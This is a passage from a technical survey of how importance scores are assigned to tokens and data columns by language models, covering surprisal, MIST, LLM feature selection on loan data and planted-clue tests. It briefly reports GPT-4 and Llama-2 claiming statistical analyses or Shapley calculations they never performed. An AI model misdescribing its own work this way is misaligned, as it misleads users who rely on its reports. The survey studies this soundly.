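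It is also unclear how much any of this tests surprisal, because the main compressor appears to have been LLMLingua-2. The paper plans a comparison with LLMLingua and Selective Context but reports only predictions for it.

### Which reasoning tokens does the answer depend on?

Zhao and colleagues measured importance inside the model, using 100 worked solutions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model. They scored each token of a solution in two ways:

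- **Necessity:** they set the token's internal representation to zero and measured how far the log probability of the correct answer fell.
- **Sufficiency:** they gave the model the problem without the solution, inserted that one token's representation at the final position, and measured how far the log probability of the correct answer rose.

These scores are graded versions of the definitions given earlier for sets of words. Both had some predictive value. Keeping the tokens with the highest necessity scores preserved the answer better than keeping tokens at random or by position, no matter how many tokens were kept. Inserting the tokens with the highest sufficiency scores recovered much more of the answer's probability than inserting random tokens or control vectors of the same size.

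But the two scores picked out different tokens. Spearman's rho between them averaged −0.07, and only 28% of the tokens in the top 30% by one score were also in the top 30% by the other. Two random selections would share about 30%.

Repetition could explain part of this, because two statements of the same intermediate result would act like "dull" and "tedious". The sufficiency test could also give an equals sign a high score for information that came from the numbers before it, because attention may already have carried that information into the equals sign's representation. In one example about a purchase, a faster version of the necessity score favoured figures such as $4, 30 and $120, while the sufficiency score favoured tokens to do with spending, currency and equality.

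The necessity scores also have a weakness because zeroing a representation can produce states that never occurred in training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing it in every layer at once may badly disrupt the computation. Without a measure of how noisy each score is, we can't tell to what extent the near-zero correlation reflects a real difference between necessity and sufficiency.

They compared surprisal with their compression method, MIST, but not with the exact scores on those 100 solutions. MIST combines fast gradient-based estimates of necessity and sufficiency. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, the top 30% of tokens by estimate and the top 30% by exact score overlapped by 72% for necessity and 68% for sufficiency.

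For the comparison, they shortened reasoning traces with each method and trained models to write in the shortened style. These are the average changes in accuracy, relative to training on full traces:

| Problems and model | MIST | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | −2.4% | −29.2% |
| School mathematics, Mistral-7B | −1.3% | −39.5% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | +5.3% | −14.1% |
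| Competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2% | −14.1% |

Training Mistral-7B on the surprisal-based traces shortened its output by 26%, compared with 13% for MIST. But with Qwen2.5-7B, MIST shortened the output more and still lost far less accuracy.

The kinds of token each method kept suggest a reason. When both kept half of the tokens in school mathematics traces, MIST retained 75% of the numbers and surprisal retained 33%. Random selection would have retained about 50%, so surprisal removed numbers more often than chance would. This is much better evidence for Johnson's claim than the perplexity averages, at least for reasoning traces. The pattern makes sense because the model can copy many of the numbers in a trace from the problem or calculate them. After "$4 × 30 =", for example, a competent model gives the correct answer a probability close to 1.

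Selecting tokens by surprisal also kept words such as "therefore" and "so". A writer can begin a reasoning step in many ways, so the model can't easily predict which word comes next, even if the choice makes no difference to the answer.

This comparison shows which traces make better training material. That isn't quite the same as showing which tokens the original model's answer depended on. MIST also has a large advantage because it uses the correct answer to score each token.

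### Adding the answer to the score

The 2025 compression study by Yuan and colleagues keeps the idea of surprisal but brings in the task. It computes a token's perplexity twice, once from the earlier part of the trace alone and once with the problem and its correct answer added. With *v* for the problem and answer together, the score of token $t_i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})} - \frac{1}{P(t_i \mid v, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})}$$

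A token scores highly if knowing the problem and answer makes it much easier to predict. An arbitrary choice between "so" and "therefore" should score near zero, since knowing the answer doesn't help predict it.

If we take the difference between the two surprisals instead, Bayes' rule gives it a simple meaning:

$$\log \frac{P(t_i \mid v, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})}{P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})} = \log \frac{P(v \mid t_1,\dots,t_i)}{P(v \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})}$$

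The right-hand side is how much the token raises the log probability of the problem and answer, so this version measures an association between the token and the task, which plain surprisal doesn't. It still gives a low score to a number that the earlier trace already makes predictable, because the problem and answer can't make that number much more predictable.

The researchers dealt with this by also training the scoring model. They had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, select 8 million essential tokens from 54 million tokens of mathematical reasoning, and trained the scorer to predict those selections from the problem and answer. In their example, the trained scorer kept the 3 in "1/3".

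They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on traces shortened by their method and by LLMLingua. With 74% of the tokens kept, their method gave 86.4% accuracy on 500 competition problems, compared with 60.4% for LLMLingua with 73% kept and 90.2% for full traces. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new score from that of the specially trained scorer, so part of the gain may come from DeepSeek-R1's judgement about which tokens matter.

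### What surprisal does predict

The best evidence that a token's surprisal indicates its importance comes from storing text. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) searched for a single input vector that would make an unchanged language model reproduce a passage exactly. They adjusted the vector until the model reproduced the first token, then added one token at a time, adjusting the vector again after each addition. The number of adjustments each new token required measures how hard it was to compress.

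Tokens with higher surprisal tended to need more adjustments. Across four models, Spearman's rho between the two ranged from 0.44 to 0.59, and the correlation was positive in all 50 passages for each model. Controlling for position raised the range to between 0.49 and 0.66, so the correlation isn't explained by later tokens being harder. Surprisal is still only a moderate guide, and Tarasov and colleagues suggest that repeated structure and interactions between tokens account for some of the remaining variation.

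This supports surprisal as a measure of importance when the task is to reproduce the text, because every token is then part of the required output and its surprisal is roughly the amount of information that the vector has to supply. It gives us no reason to think that a surprising token matters when the required output is something else, such as the sentiment of a review or the answer to a sum.

The same experiments show that a vector can enable a model to reproduce a text without helping it use that text. The researchers placed the optimised vector in front of the original text and tested Llama-3.1-8B on choosing the right ending for a passage. Accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, even though the vector encoded the text perfectly and the original text was still there. On a test that required the model to write its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm.

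Surprisal has also done poorly as a general guide to where to look inside a model. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) used surprisal to look for token positions where a written description of the model's internal state would mention a threat, such as a hidden instruction. Surprisal scored between 0.49 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

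The evidence that predictable tokens can be deleted is stronger than the evidence that surprising ones are important. Early results with Selective Context suggest that much of the predictable text in ordinary prose can be removed. Even on reasoning traces, removing about a tenth of the tokens with LLMLingua lowered accuracy on the competition problems only from 90.2% to 84.4%. But a compressor can succeed even if many of the words it keeps are as useless as the ones it deletes, so these results don't show that surprising tokens are important.

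### Does the expected word explain a model's preference?

Sometimes the output we want to explain is the probability of a sentence. Linguists test models with minimal pairs, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The log probability of a sentence is minus the sum of its tokens' surprisals, so we can divide the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities exactly among their tokens.

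Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, asked how much of such a preference comes from the words that should decide it. They wrote a prompt that correctly labelled one sentence as grammatical and the other as ungrammatical, then swapped the sentences to make an incorrect prompt. A model passed if its overall perplexity was lower on the correct prompt. They compared each token's perplexity in the two prompts and calculated what share of the total change came from the words that should matter, here "herself" and "himself".

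The researchers tested four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on grammar, on whether a subject or object should be a living thing, on stereotypes and on ambiguous sentences. The expected words changed more than other tokens, but they accounted for at most about 50% of the shift on the first three kinds of test, and sometimes all of it on ambiguous sentences. Models could also score well on a test without concentrating the change on the expected words. The researchers conclude that the models rely partly on other cues.

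The 50% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the measure behind it averages the shares of the expected words and then subtracts the share of a typical token. If "herself" and "himself" together account for the entire change, their average share is 50%, so that is about the highest result we could expect for a pair of expected words. In a check with nonsense sentences that differed in one real word, the measure peaked at about 0.6 instead of 1. A simpler measure adds the shares instead of averaging them, which avoids this ceiling. It does not correlate with accuracy, which supports the paper's conclusion better than the 50% figure does.

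Another problem with raw perplexity is that it doesn't add up across tokens to the model's preference, as surprisal does. Suppose one token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0005 and another's falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The first token accounts for 98% of the change in perplexity but only 23% of the change in surprisal. Prins and colleagues chose perplexity to make very improbable words stand out. This helps to find spikes, but it can make the wrong token look like the main source of the preference.

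Even if surprisal correctly divided the preference among the tokens, it would show only where the preference appears. In the Katherine sentences, nearly all of the difference should fall on the last word. But "herself" is more probable than "himself" because "Katherine" comes earlier in the sentence. The name has the same surprisal in both sentences, yet changing it to "Thomas" should reverse the preference, so the preference also depends on the name.

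## Do a language model's feature scores show which features matter in the data?

Lenders keep tables of past loans, with a row for each loan and columns for details such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. To find out which columns help predict default, a statistician would normally fit a model to the rows. Researchers have recently tried asking a language model instead, often giving it only the column names.

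### Three ways to score a column

A language model can score the income column in at least three ways:

1. Describe one applicant, get the model's probability that the applicant will repay, and measure how much that probability depends on the stated income.
2. Ask how important income is for predicting repayment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and take the number the model writes, such as 0.8.
3. Ask whether income is relevant, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

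Attributing a language model's prediction to its input features shows which features the prediction depends on. This is evidence about which features matter for loan repayment only to the extent that the model predicts repayment well. If we instead ask the model directly whether the income column matters, its answer draws on what it learned about income and repayment in training, whether we read the text or the probabilities. Two banks with identical column names would get identical scores, even if income predicted repayment at only one of them.

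A score that a model writes, such as 0.8, is generated text rather than a token probability, and the two can differ even when researchers ask the model for a probability. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) used both written and token probabilities to predict facts about people in US census data. The token probabilities predicted outcomes well but were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often the outcomes occurred. For models trained to follow instructions, asking for a written probability improved calibration considerably but made the predictions slightly less accurate. Most of the studies below used written scores, so their results may not hold for token probabilities.

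### Reading the probability of "yes"

Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, gave GPT-3 a description of a prediction task and one column, and asked for "Y" if the column was important or "N" if it wasn't. The column's score is

$$\log P(\text{Y}) - \log P(\text{N})$$

If "Y" has probability 0.6 and "N" has 0.2, the score is ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A researcher keeps the columns that score above a threshold.

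To test this, they mixed columns from pairs of unrelated datasets. In three of four pairings, the scores separated the two sets of columns completely. In the fourth, which combined breast-cancer measurements with census records, a few census columns, including age and gender, scored as important. Age and gender do affect the risk of breast cancer, but these values came from people in a different dataset, so the scores reflected a real-world relationship that was absent from the data.

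A newer method, LoID, also gives a direction. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, use sentences such as "The impact of income on loan repayment is" and read the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. With $P^+$ and $P^-$ for those probabilities, the score is the log-odds of "positive" when only these two answers count:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{P^+}{P^+ + P^-}$$

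Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02 give a log ratio of ln(0.30/0.02) = ln 15 ≈ 2.7. The method averages this log ratio over several paraphrases and uses the standard deviation as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

The score measures how strongly the model's probabilities favour one direction, not the size of the effect. A model might assign a probability near 1 to a slightly longer employment history helping repayment, even though it helps very little. "Negative" can also mean "harmful", so a model might complete "The impact of smoking on stroke is" with "negative" although smoking raises the risk. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that other patterns from training can affect the score, and try to write sentences that favour neither word.

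### Asking for a written score

The best-known study of written scores is by Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, who tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama-2. They used three methods:

- LLM-Score asks for a number between 0 and 1 for one column at a time.
- LLM-Rank asks the model to put all the columns in order.
- LLM-Seq asks which column to add next, and reports how well the columns chosen so far predict the outcome.

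They then trained simple predictors on the chosen columns. When they kept the top 30%, GPT-4's choices worked about as well as those of standard methods such as the LASSO, a regression that sets the weights of less useful columns to zero. This also held on datasets published after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't fully explain this.

Jeong and colleagues also compared their methods with Choi and colleagues' token probabilities, using the Llama-2 models on 14 datasets. The average of the three written methods did better in 22 of the 42 comparisons and token probabilities did better in 20, so neither had a clear advantage for selecting columns.

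It is much less clear what a written score measures. Researchers used Kendall's tau to compare how LLM-Score ranks features with how six conventional measures rank them. These included SHAP, permutation importance (how much a predictor's performance drops when one column's values are shuffled between rows), mutual information and two kinds of correlation. Larger models' scores generally agreed better with these measures, but the scores didn't consistently match any one of them.

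The models' explanations didn't reliably show where their scores came from. GPT-4 gave the number of pregnancies a score of 0.7 for predicting diabetes and wrote that this was based partly on "statistical analysis", but when challenged, it acknowledged that it had no data. The Llama-2 models often described training a predictor and calculating Shapley values, though they had done neither. The rankings also changed when the question asked for scores from 0 to 10 or from 8 to 24 instead of from 0 to 1, although larger models were less sensitive to the scale.

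### How much comes from the column names?

When Jeong and colleagues replaced the column names with labels such as "feature_1", GPT-4's selection performance on one credit dataset fell from 0.80 to 0.57. Random selection got 0.70. (These figures average the predictor's performance over different numbers of selected columns.)

Giving the model rows of data doesn't seem to be a good substitute for giving it feature names. Li, Tan and Liu (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection*, found that written scores usually led to better selections when they were based on descriptions rather than sample values. With sample values, classification performance fell for all four models when the number of samples rose from 64 to 128.

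A newer comparison is less favourable to language models. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, gave models the column names and summary statistics, and had them write out a list of columns to keep. They trained the same kind of predictor on each selection and averaged the results over three classification and three regression datasets:

| Selection method | Columns kept | Classification (AUC) | Regression (R²) |
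|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| LASSO | 67% | 0.910 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost importance | 49% | 0.897 | 0.689 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 |

AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and R² is the share of the outcome's variation that the predictor explains. The conventional methods had an unfair advantage because they saw the rows later used for testing. But when Memar and colleagues restricted these methods to the training rows and about a third of the columns, the methods still generally beat the 7-billion-parameter models. Both language models are much weaker than the best ones of 2026, which might do better.

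Memar and colleagues also hid the column names or swapped them between columns, keeping the number of selected columns fixed. For Qwen2.5-7B, hiding the names lowered R² in regression by 0.20 on average, and swapping them lowered it by 0.16. In classification, AUC fell by only 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. The value of names therefore depends heavily on the dataset, and the quality of a score based on names depends on how well the names match the data.

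### Good selections don't require correct scores

On Memar and colleagues' Parkinson's disease dataset, nine of the ten selection methods they tested gave an R² between 0.883 and 0.896. One of the nine kept every column, while several others kept about a third on average across all the study's datasets. These R² values are too close to show which method ranked the columns correctly.

A few very informative columns can also make a whole selection look good. Choi and colleagues used census data to predict whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes. Logistic regression was 95% accurate with the 59 columns their method selected, 94% with all the columns and 64% with a set of 16 from earlier research. The jump from 64% to 94% suggests that some columns nearly determine the answer. Any selection containing them would do well, so the result is weak evidence that the other columns were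 scored well.

Columns can also duplicate each other. LendingClub, a US lender, published loan records that include the top and bottom of a range for each borrower's FICO score, a common credit rating. In every example application printed by Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, the top is exactly four points above the bottom. If *L* is the lower value, a linear model with weights *a* and *b* for the two columns computes

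$$aL + b(L+4) = (a+b)L + 4b$$

The last term is a constant that the model's intercept can absorb, so only the sum *a* + *b* affects the predictions. One language model could score the lower value 0.9 and the upper value 0, and another could do the reverse. Their scores would contradict each other, but predictors trained on the features each one selected would perform equally well. As with "dull" and "tedious", each column predicts the outcome on its own but adds nothing once the other is included.

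Correct scores can lead to a poor selection for the same reason. LLM-Score scores each column separately, so it could correctly give both FICO columns high scores, and two of the selected features would then carry the same information.

### Comparisons with conventional credit models

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, attributed language models' predictions to the columns of LendingClub's data. They asked three models to write the probability that a loan would be repaid, then used SHAP to divide that number among 21 columns. So although this study attributes a probability, it is a written one. They compared the results with LightGBM, a conventional predictor based on decision trees and trained on the same data. Here is the average importance of five columns:

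| Model | Grade | Sub-grade | Interest rate | Annual income | Length of loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

AlMarri and colleagues give figures for ten of the 21 columns. Kendall's tau between LightGBM and the language models, calculated from those figures, is 0.02 for Gemma, 0.04 for Llama and −0.04 for Qwen. These values indicate almost no agreement in how they rank the ten columns, although the paper describes a strong overlap in the top columns. Agreement might be better over all 21 if the remaining columns matter little in every model.

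Much of the disagreement comes from one redundant column. LendingClub's sub-grades, such as B3, already contain the grade, B. LightGBM relied mainly on the sub-grade, while all three language models relied most on the grade. If we leave out the grade, tau rises to 0.28, 0.31 and 0.19. Using the grade instead of the sub-grade is hardly a disagreement about what predicts default. SHAP also varies the two columns separately, which can produce impossible applications, such as a loan with grade A and sub-grade F5. This raises the same doubts as deleting a word and leaving a broken sentence.

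Higher interest rates also raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment but lowered the language models'. Lenders charge risky borrowers more, so we would expect higher rates to go with more defaults if we looked at rates alone. LightGBM may show the reverse because it had already taken most of this information from the sub-grade, so the interest rate accounted only for what remained. In that case both directions could be correct, with the language models' describing the interest rate alone and LightGBM's describing it after accounting for sub-grade.

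The language models' attributions are weaker evidence about loans than LightGBM's because the models' predictions were worse. LightGBM had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Gemma, 0.65 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. The attributions are still useful for auditing the language models. For example, Gemma's written explanation was that a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely, but SHAP showed that high ratios raised its predicted chance of repayment.

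Geng and colleagues asked a different question. They showed GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a borrower's details and the default probability predicted by a conventional model, and asked for a written ranking of the columns that contributed most to that prediction. The language models never saw how the conventional model worked. The table shows the average share of its top four columns that they named:

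| Conventional model | No examples | Two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6–20% | 18–52% |
| XGBoost | 10–23% | 20–38% |

Choosing four of the 24 columns at random would score 17% on average, so some of the language models did worse than chance when given no examples. When given the correct ranking and told to copy it, the models made one mistake in 3,000 responses.

These results are strong evidence against using a language model's general knowledge to explain a particular lender's decisions, but weaker evidence that the rankings are wrong about borrowers. The logistic regression predicted poorly, so its top columns aren't a reliable guide to what predicts default, let alone what causes it.

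### Rankings that change from run to run

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a written score can change when someone repeats the question. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) measured this with survey data in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*. They asked six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to write a score from 0 to 100 for how much each survey question would help predict the answer to another. They repeated this 100 times for the smaller models and 30 times for the two largest.

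They measured the agreement between runs with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every run gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the runs have nothing in common. For *m* runs that each rank *n* questions without ties,

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

To find *S*, we add up each question's ranks over all the runs, then sum the squared differences between these totals and their average. Each model's mean W was between 0.25 and 0.5. With 100 runs, this range corresponds to an average Spearman's rho of about 0.24 to 0.49 between pairs of runs.

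Low reliability limits validity, because runs that disagree with each other can't all match the true ranking. The average Spearman's rho between the runs and any fixed ranking, including the correct one, can't exceed √W, which is 0.5 when W is 0.25 and 0.71 when W is 0.5. A researcher who asks the model only once should therefore expect at best a moderate match with the true ranking, even if the model's errors are purely random.

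Averaging many runs removes most of the random variation, and Fröhling and colleagues averaged the scores before choosing the top five questions. These choices still worked less well than choices based on simple correlations or on a random forest, a conventional predictor, so random variation wasn't the only problem. However, they judged each choice by giving a language model each person's answers to the five questions and measuring how closely it reproduced the overall distribution of responses. This is only an indirect test of which questions matter in the data.

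LoID reads token probabilities rather than randomly sampled words, so it gives the same score each time for the same model and sentences. Its scores can still change with the wording, so Rezaeimanesh and colleagues measure their spread across paraphrases. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that conventional rankings also vary, depending on the rows of data used, and that combining several predictors before computing importance makes them more consistent.

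### Testing the scores against data

LoID uses these scores as a prior for regression, meaning a starting assumption that data can change. The average of a column's scores across paraphrases becomes the expected value of its weight, and their spread determines how easily the data can move that weight. But if the model gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, the prior is both wrong and hard to move.

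Statsformer, a framework from Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, uses data to decide how much influence the scores should have. They criticise both *LMPriors* and *LLM-Select* for using scores without this check. In a regression that penalises large weights, Statsformer gives a column with score $v_j$ the penalty

$$w_j = (v_j + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and α sets how strongly the scores count. Suppose income scores 0.8 and the purpose of the loan scores 0.1. With α = 1, their penalties are about 1.25 and 10, so the regression needs much stronger evidence to give the loan's purpose a large weight. With α = 0, both penalties are 1 and the scores have no effect.

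Statsformer trains several kinds of predictor at different values of α, always including 0, which ignores the language model's scores. It tests each predictor on rows left out of that predictor's training, then combines the predictors in the proportions that best predict those rows. Zhang and colleagues prove that, apart from statistical error, the combined predictor is at least as good as the best weighted combination of the individual predictors, including those that ignore the scores. In their experiments, deliberately misleading scores lost most of their influence.

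The guarantee is weakest for small datasets, where outside knowledge is most valuable, because the allowance for statistical error is larger when there are fewer rows. The held-out rows may also be unrepresentative. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues trained regressions on data with certain groups or ranges of values removed, then tested them on the full population. Priors from LoID improved performance on 13 of 15 datasets and recovered, on average, 42% of the performance lost to the missing data. Validation on rows with the same gaps might have rejected some of those helpful priors.

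Validation tests whether the scores improve predictions. Even when it works well, it can't show which of LendingClub's two FICO columns should have scored higher, because the predictions would be the same either way.

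## How can scores be checked against a known answer?

Bastings and colleagues used four attribution methods to explain a BERT classifier's prediction for one film review containing the name "eastwood". One method gave the name the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest and one put it in the middle. These scores couldn't show which method was right, because nobody knew how much the classifier relied on the name.

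Researchers check scores by building cases where they know the answer in advance. They can plant a clue in the training data and confirm that the model learned it, or simulate data from a formula they chose. In studies of AI agents, they more often compare the scores with annotations, which are judgements about what the answer should be.

### Planting a clue

Bastings and colleagues' procedure has six steps:

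1. Choose a rule for the model to learn. In the simplest one, the invented token "#0" means that a review is negative and "#1" means that it is positive.
2. Take a sample of ordinary reviews, insert one of these tokens at a random place in each, and set the label to match the token, whatever the review says. Add these reviews to the training data, which makes it 20% larger. Build a test set in the same way, with a planted token in every review.
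3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another of the same design on the original data. Both should do about equally well on ordinary reviews.
4. Run both models on the planted test set. The first should score close to 100% and the second about 50%.
5. Rank the tokens in the planted reviews with each attribution method.
6. Measure how close the planted tokens come to the top.

They did this for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. They used two sets of film reviews and one set of comments labelled as toxic or not. The models trained on planted data scored between 99.7% and 100% on the planted test sets, and the others scored 50%. The 50% score shows that the rest of the text was no guide to the planted label, so the models trained on planted data must have used the token.

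Two harder rules involve a pair of tokens. In the token-in-context rule, "#0" and "#1" count only if a third token is also present. In the ordered-pair rule, both appear and whichever comes first determines the label. For these rules, the researchers put one token of the pair into some ordinary reviews without changing the label, so that the models couldn't rely on that token alone.

Precision at *k* is the share of the *k* planted tokens that a method ranks in its top *k*, averaged over the test set *D*:

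$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

Mean rank is how far down the ranking we have to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks one token of a pair 1st and the other 13th, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 13. The two measures can disagree. On toxic comments with the ordered-pair rule, one way of scoring the LSTM's gradients had a precision of 0.56 and a mean rank of 13, while another had slightly better precision (0.60) but a much worse mean rank (21).

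Here are the precisions for three methods, as ranges over the three datasets:

| Method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Gradient length | LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
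| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

Gradient length is the size of the gradient for a token, ignoring its direction. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the numbers that represent the token and adds up the results. LIME removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the outputs, using 3,000 removals per text in these results. Bastings and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out, but LIME is the closest to it of the methods they tested.

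Gradient times input was perfect for the LSTM's single tokens and poor for BERT's, while gradient length was excellent for BERT and unreliable for the LSTM. Someone who had tested only one of these models would have recommended the wrong method for the other. The results come from one training run per model, so small differences in the table may not mean much. (For integrated gradients, the choice between probabilities and logits also mattered, as we saw earlier.)

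The planted label sometimes agrees with the review. If "#0" appears in a review that already calls the film dull, removing the token may barely change the prediction, just as removing "dull" might if "tedious" remains. The researchers therefore repeated the test with planted tokens that always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

As a control, I would also apply each method to the second model, which never learned the rule. "#0" looks nothing like an ordinary word, so a method that favoured strange tokens would get perfect precision without reflecting anything the first model had learned. In the second model, the planted token shouldn't consistently rank first unless its strangeness affects the prediction.

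### Making the other clues useless

A planted clue is a known answer only if the model couldn't have done as well without it. Zhou and colleagues found that one existing benchmark didn't meet this requirement. It paired photos of dogs and birds with distinctive backgrounds, and a model trained on them could classify the photos from either the animal or the background alone. The benchmark's developers treated the background as the correct answer, but nobody could tell which of the two the model had used.

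To fix this, they scramble the labels before planting the clue. Each label stays the same with probability *r* and flips otherwise, so a model using only the original features has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.5 the limit is 50%, and any accuracy above that must come from the planted clue.

They applied this to 12,000 beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The models reached over 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using these articles. Yet over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the models' attention weights, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label, while those in the first half were all "a" or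 all "the" at random. The useful articles got 12.0% of the attention and the useless ones got 12.6%.

The beer reviews also show why agreement with human highlights is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. One review calls the beer "one of the best I have ever had". Nearly any reader would highlight "best", but with random labels that word did not help predict the label, and the model relied on "a" and "the". Human highlights are still a reasonable standard if we want an explanation to help people label text.

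A model can also use the absence of a clue. In experiments with bird photos, Zhou and colleagues altered only the positive images, for example by adding a watermark. A model could then predict "negative" because the watermark was missing, so they counted the empty corner of a negative image as part of the correct answer. SHAP did best of the five methods, but on average it gave the correct regions only 69% of its total score when they covered 40% of the image. It was often easier to detect a watermark that was present than one that was missing. Similarly, if "#1" marked positive reviews and nothing marked negative ones, leave-one-out could not reveal that the model was relying on the missing token in a negative review, because there would be no "#1" to delete.

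### When we know the formula

For tables of data, researchers can write the formula themselves. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated an outcome *Y* by adding up the effects of 12 features and some random noise:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g(X_1) + \dots + \beta_{12}\, g(X_{12}) + \varepsilon$$

In one study, researchers trained 200 neural networks on data constructed so that four features had a weak effect (β = 0.1), four a medium one (0.4) and four a strong one (1.0). They then measured the correlation between each feature's scores and its true contributions, $\beta_j g(x_j)$, over 1,000 test rows. Shapley-based scores correlated strongly with the true contributions, especially for strong effects. For plain gradients, the correlations for continuous features were scattered around zero.

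But gradients did very well at finding which features mattered. In a simulation where only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, they separated those 10 from the rest almost perfectly when the effects were linear. For example, if the outcome is 2*X*, the gradient is 2 in every row, which correctly shows that *X* matters. The gradient is still 2 whether *X* is 3 and contributes 6 or *X* is 0 and contributes nothing, so it can't measure how much *X* adds in a particular row.

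A formula shows what matters in the data, but it shows what the model uses only if the model learned the formula. Suppose the length of a borrower's employment has a true effect of 0.1, but a network with only 2,000 training rows fails to learn it because of noise. A score of zero would then be correct for the network, even though employment length matters in the data. Koenen and Wright expect even a good method to detect weak effects less accurately, because the networks learn them less well. Low correlations for weak effects therefore don't show whether the method or the network fell short.

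Correlated features would widen this gap. If the formula used the lower of LendingClub's two FICO columns, a network could rely entirely on the upper one and predict just as well. Koenen and Wright left out correlated features and interactions, so their networks had fewer ways to depart from the formula than networks trained on real loans would.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses networks built by hand instead of trained, so the correct scores are known. In one of these networks, some inputs add the same amount to the logit of every class. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so those inputs should score zero.

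Even when we know a network's whole mechanism, we still have to decide how to divide credit among its inputs. Lee and colleagues' benchmark includes networks that compute "A or B" and "A and B", and compares each method's scores with one expected set. But leave-one-out and Shapley values scored "dull" and "tedious" differently, and both were correct under their own definitions. A low score on an "A or B" network may therefore only mean that the method and the benchmark define importance differently.

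### Tests on generative models

With a generative model, researchers can plant the clue in the prompt instead of the training data. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles with ten worked examples, only one of which reveals the rule. For instance, "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" could mean "add two letters" or "double the letters". The example "vvv → vvvvv" rules out doubling, so the answer for "i" is "iii", not "ii". A good attribution method should rank the "vvv" example first.

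Ye and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, after training them on the puzzles and discarding any questions the models still got wrong. One method, a form of leave-one-out, blocked attention to each example in turn and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell compared with that of the rival answer. This method generally worked best, which is unsurprising because the puzzles have no unique answer without the decisive example. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the design favours it.

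Even so, it ranked the decisive example first only 50% to 56% of the time on four of the five kinds of puzzle for the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B. Ye and colleagues tested the model without that example and found that it often had a default rule. On three kinds of puzzle, the model got at least 98% of the questions right when its default rule was correct. Removing the decisive example from those questions would change little.

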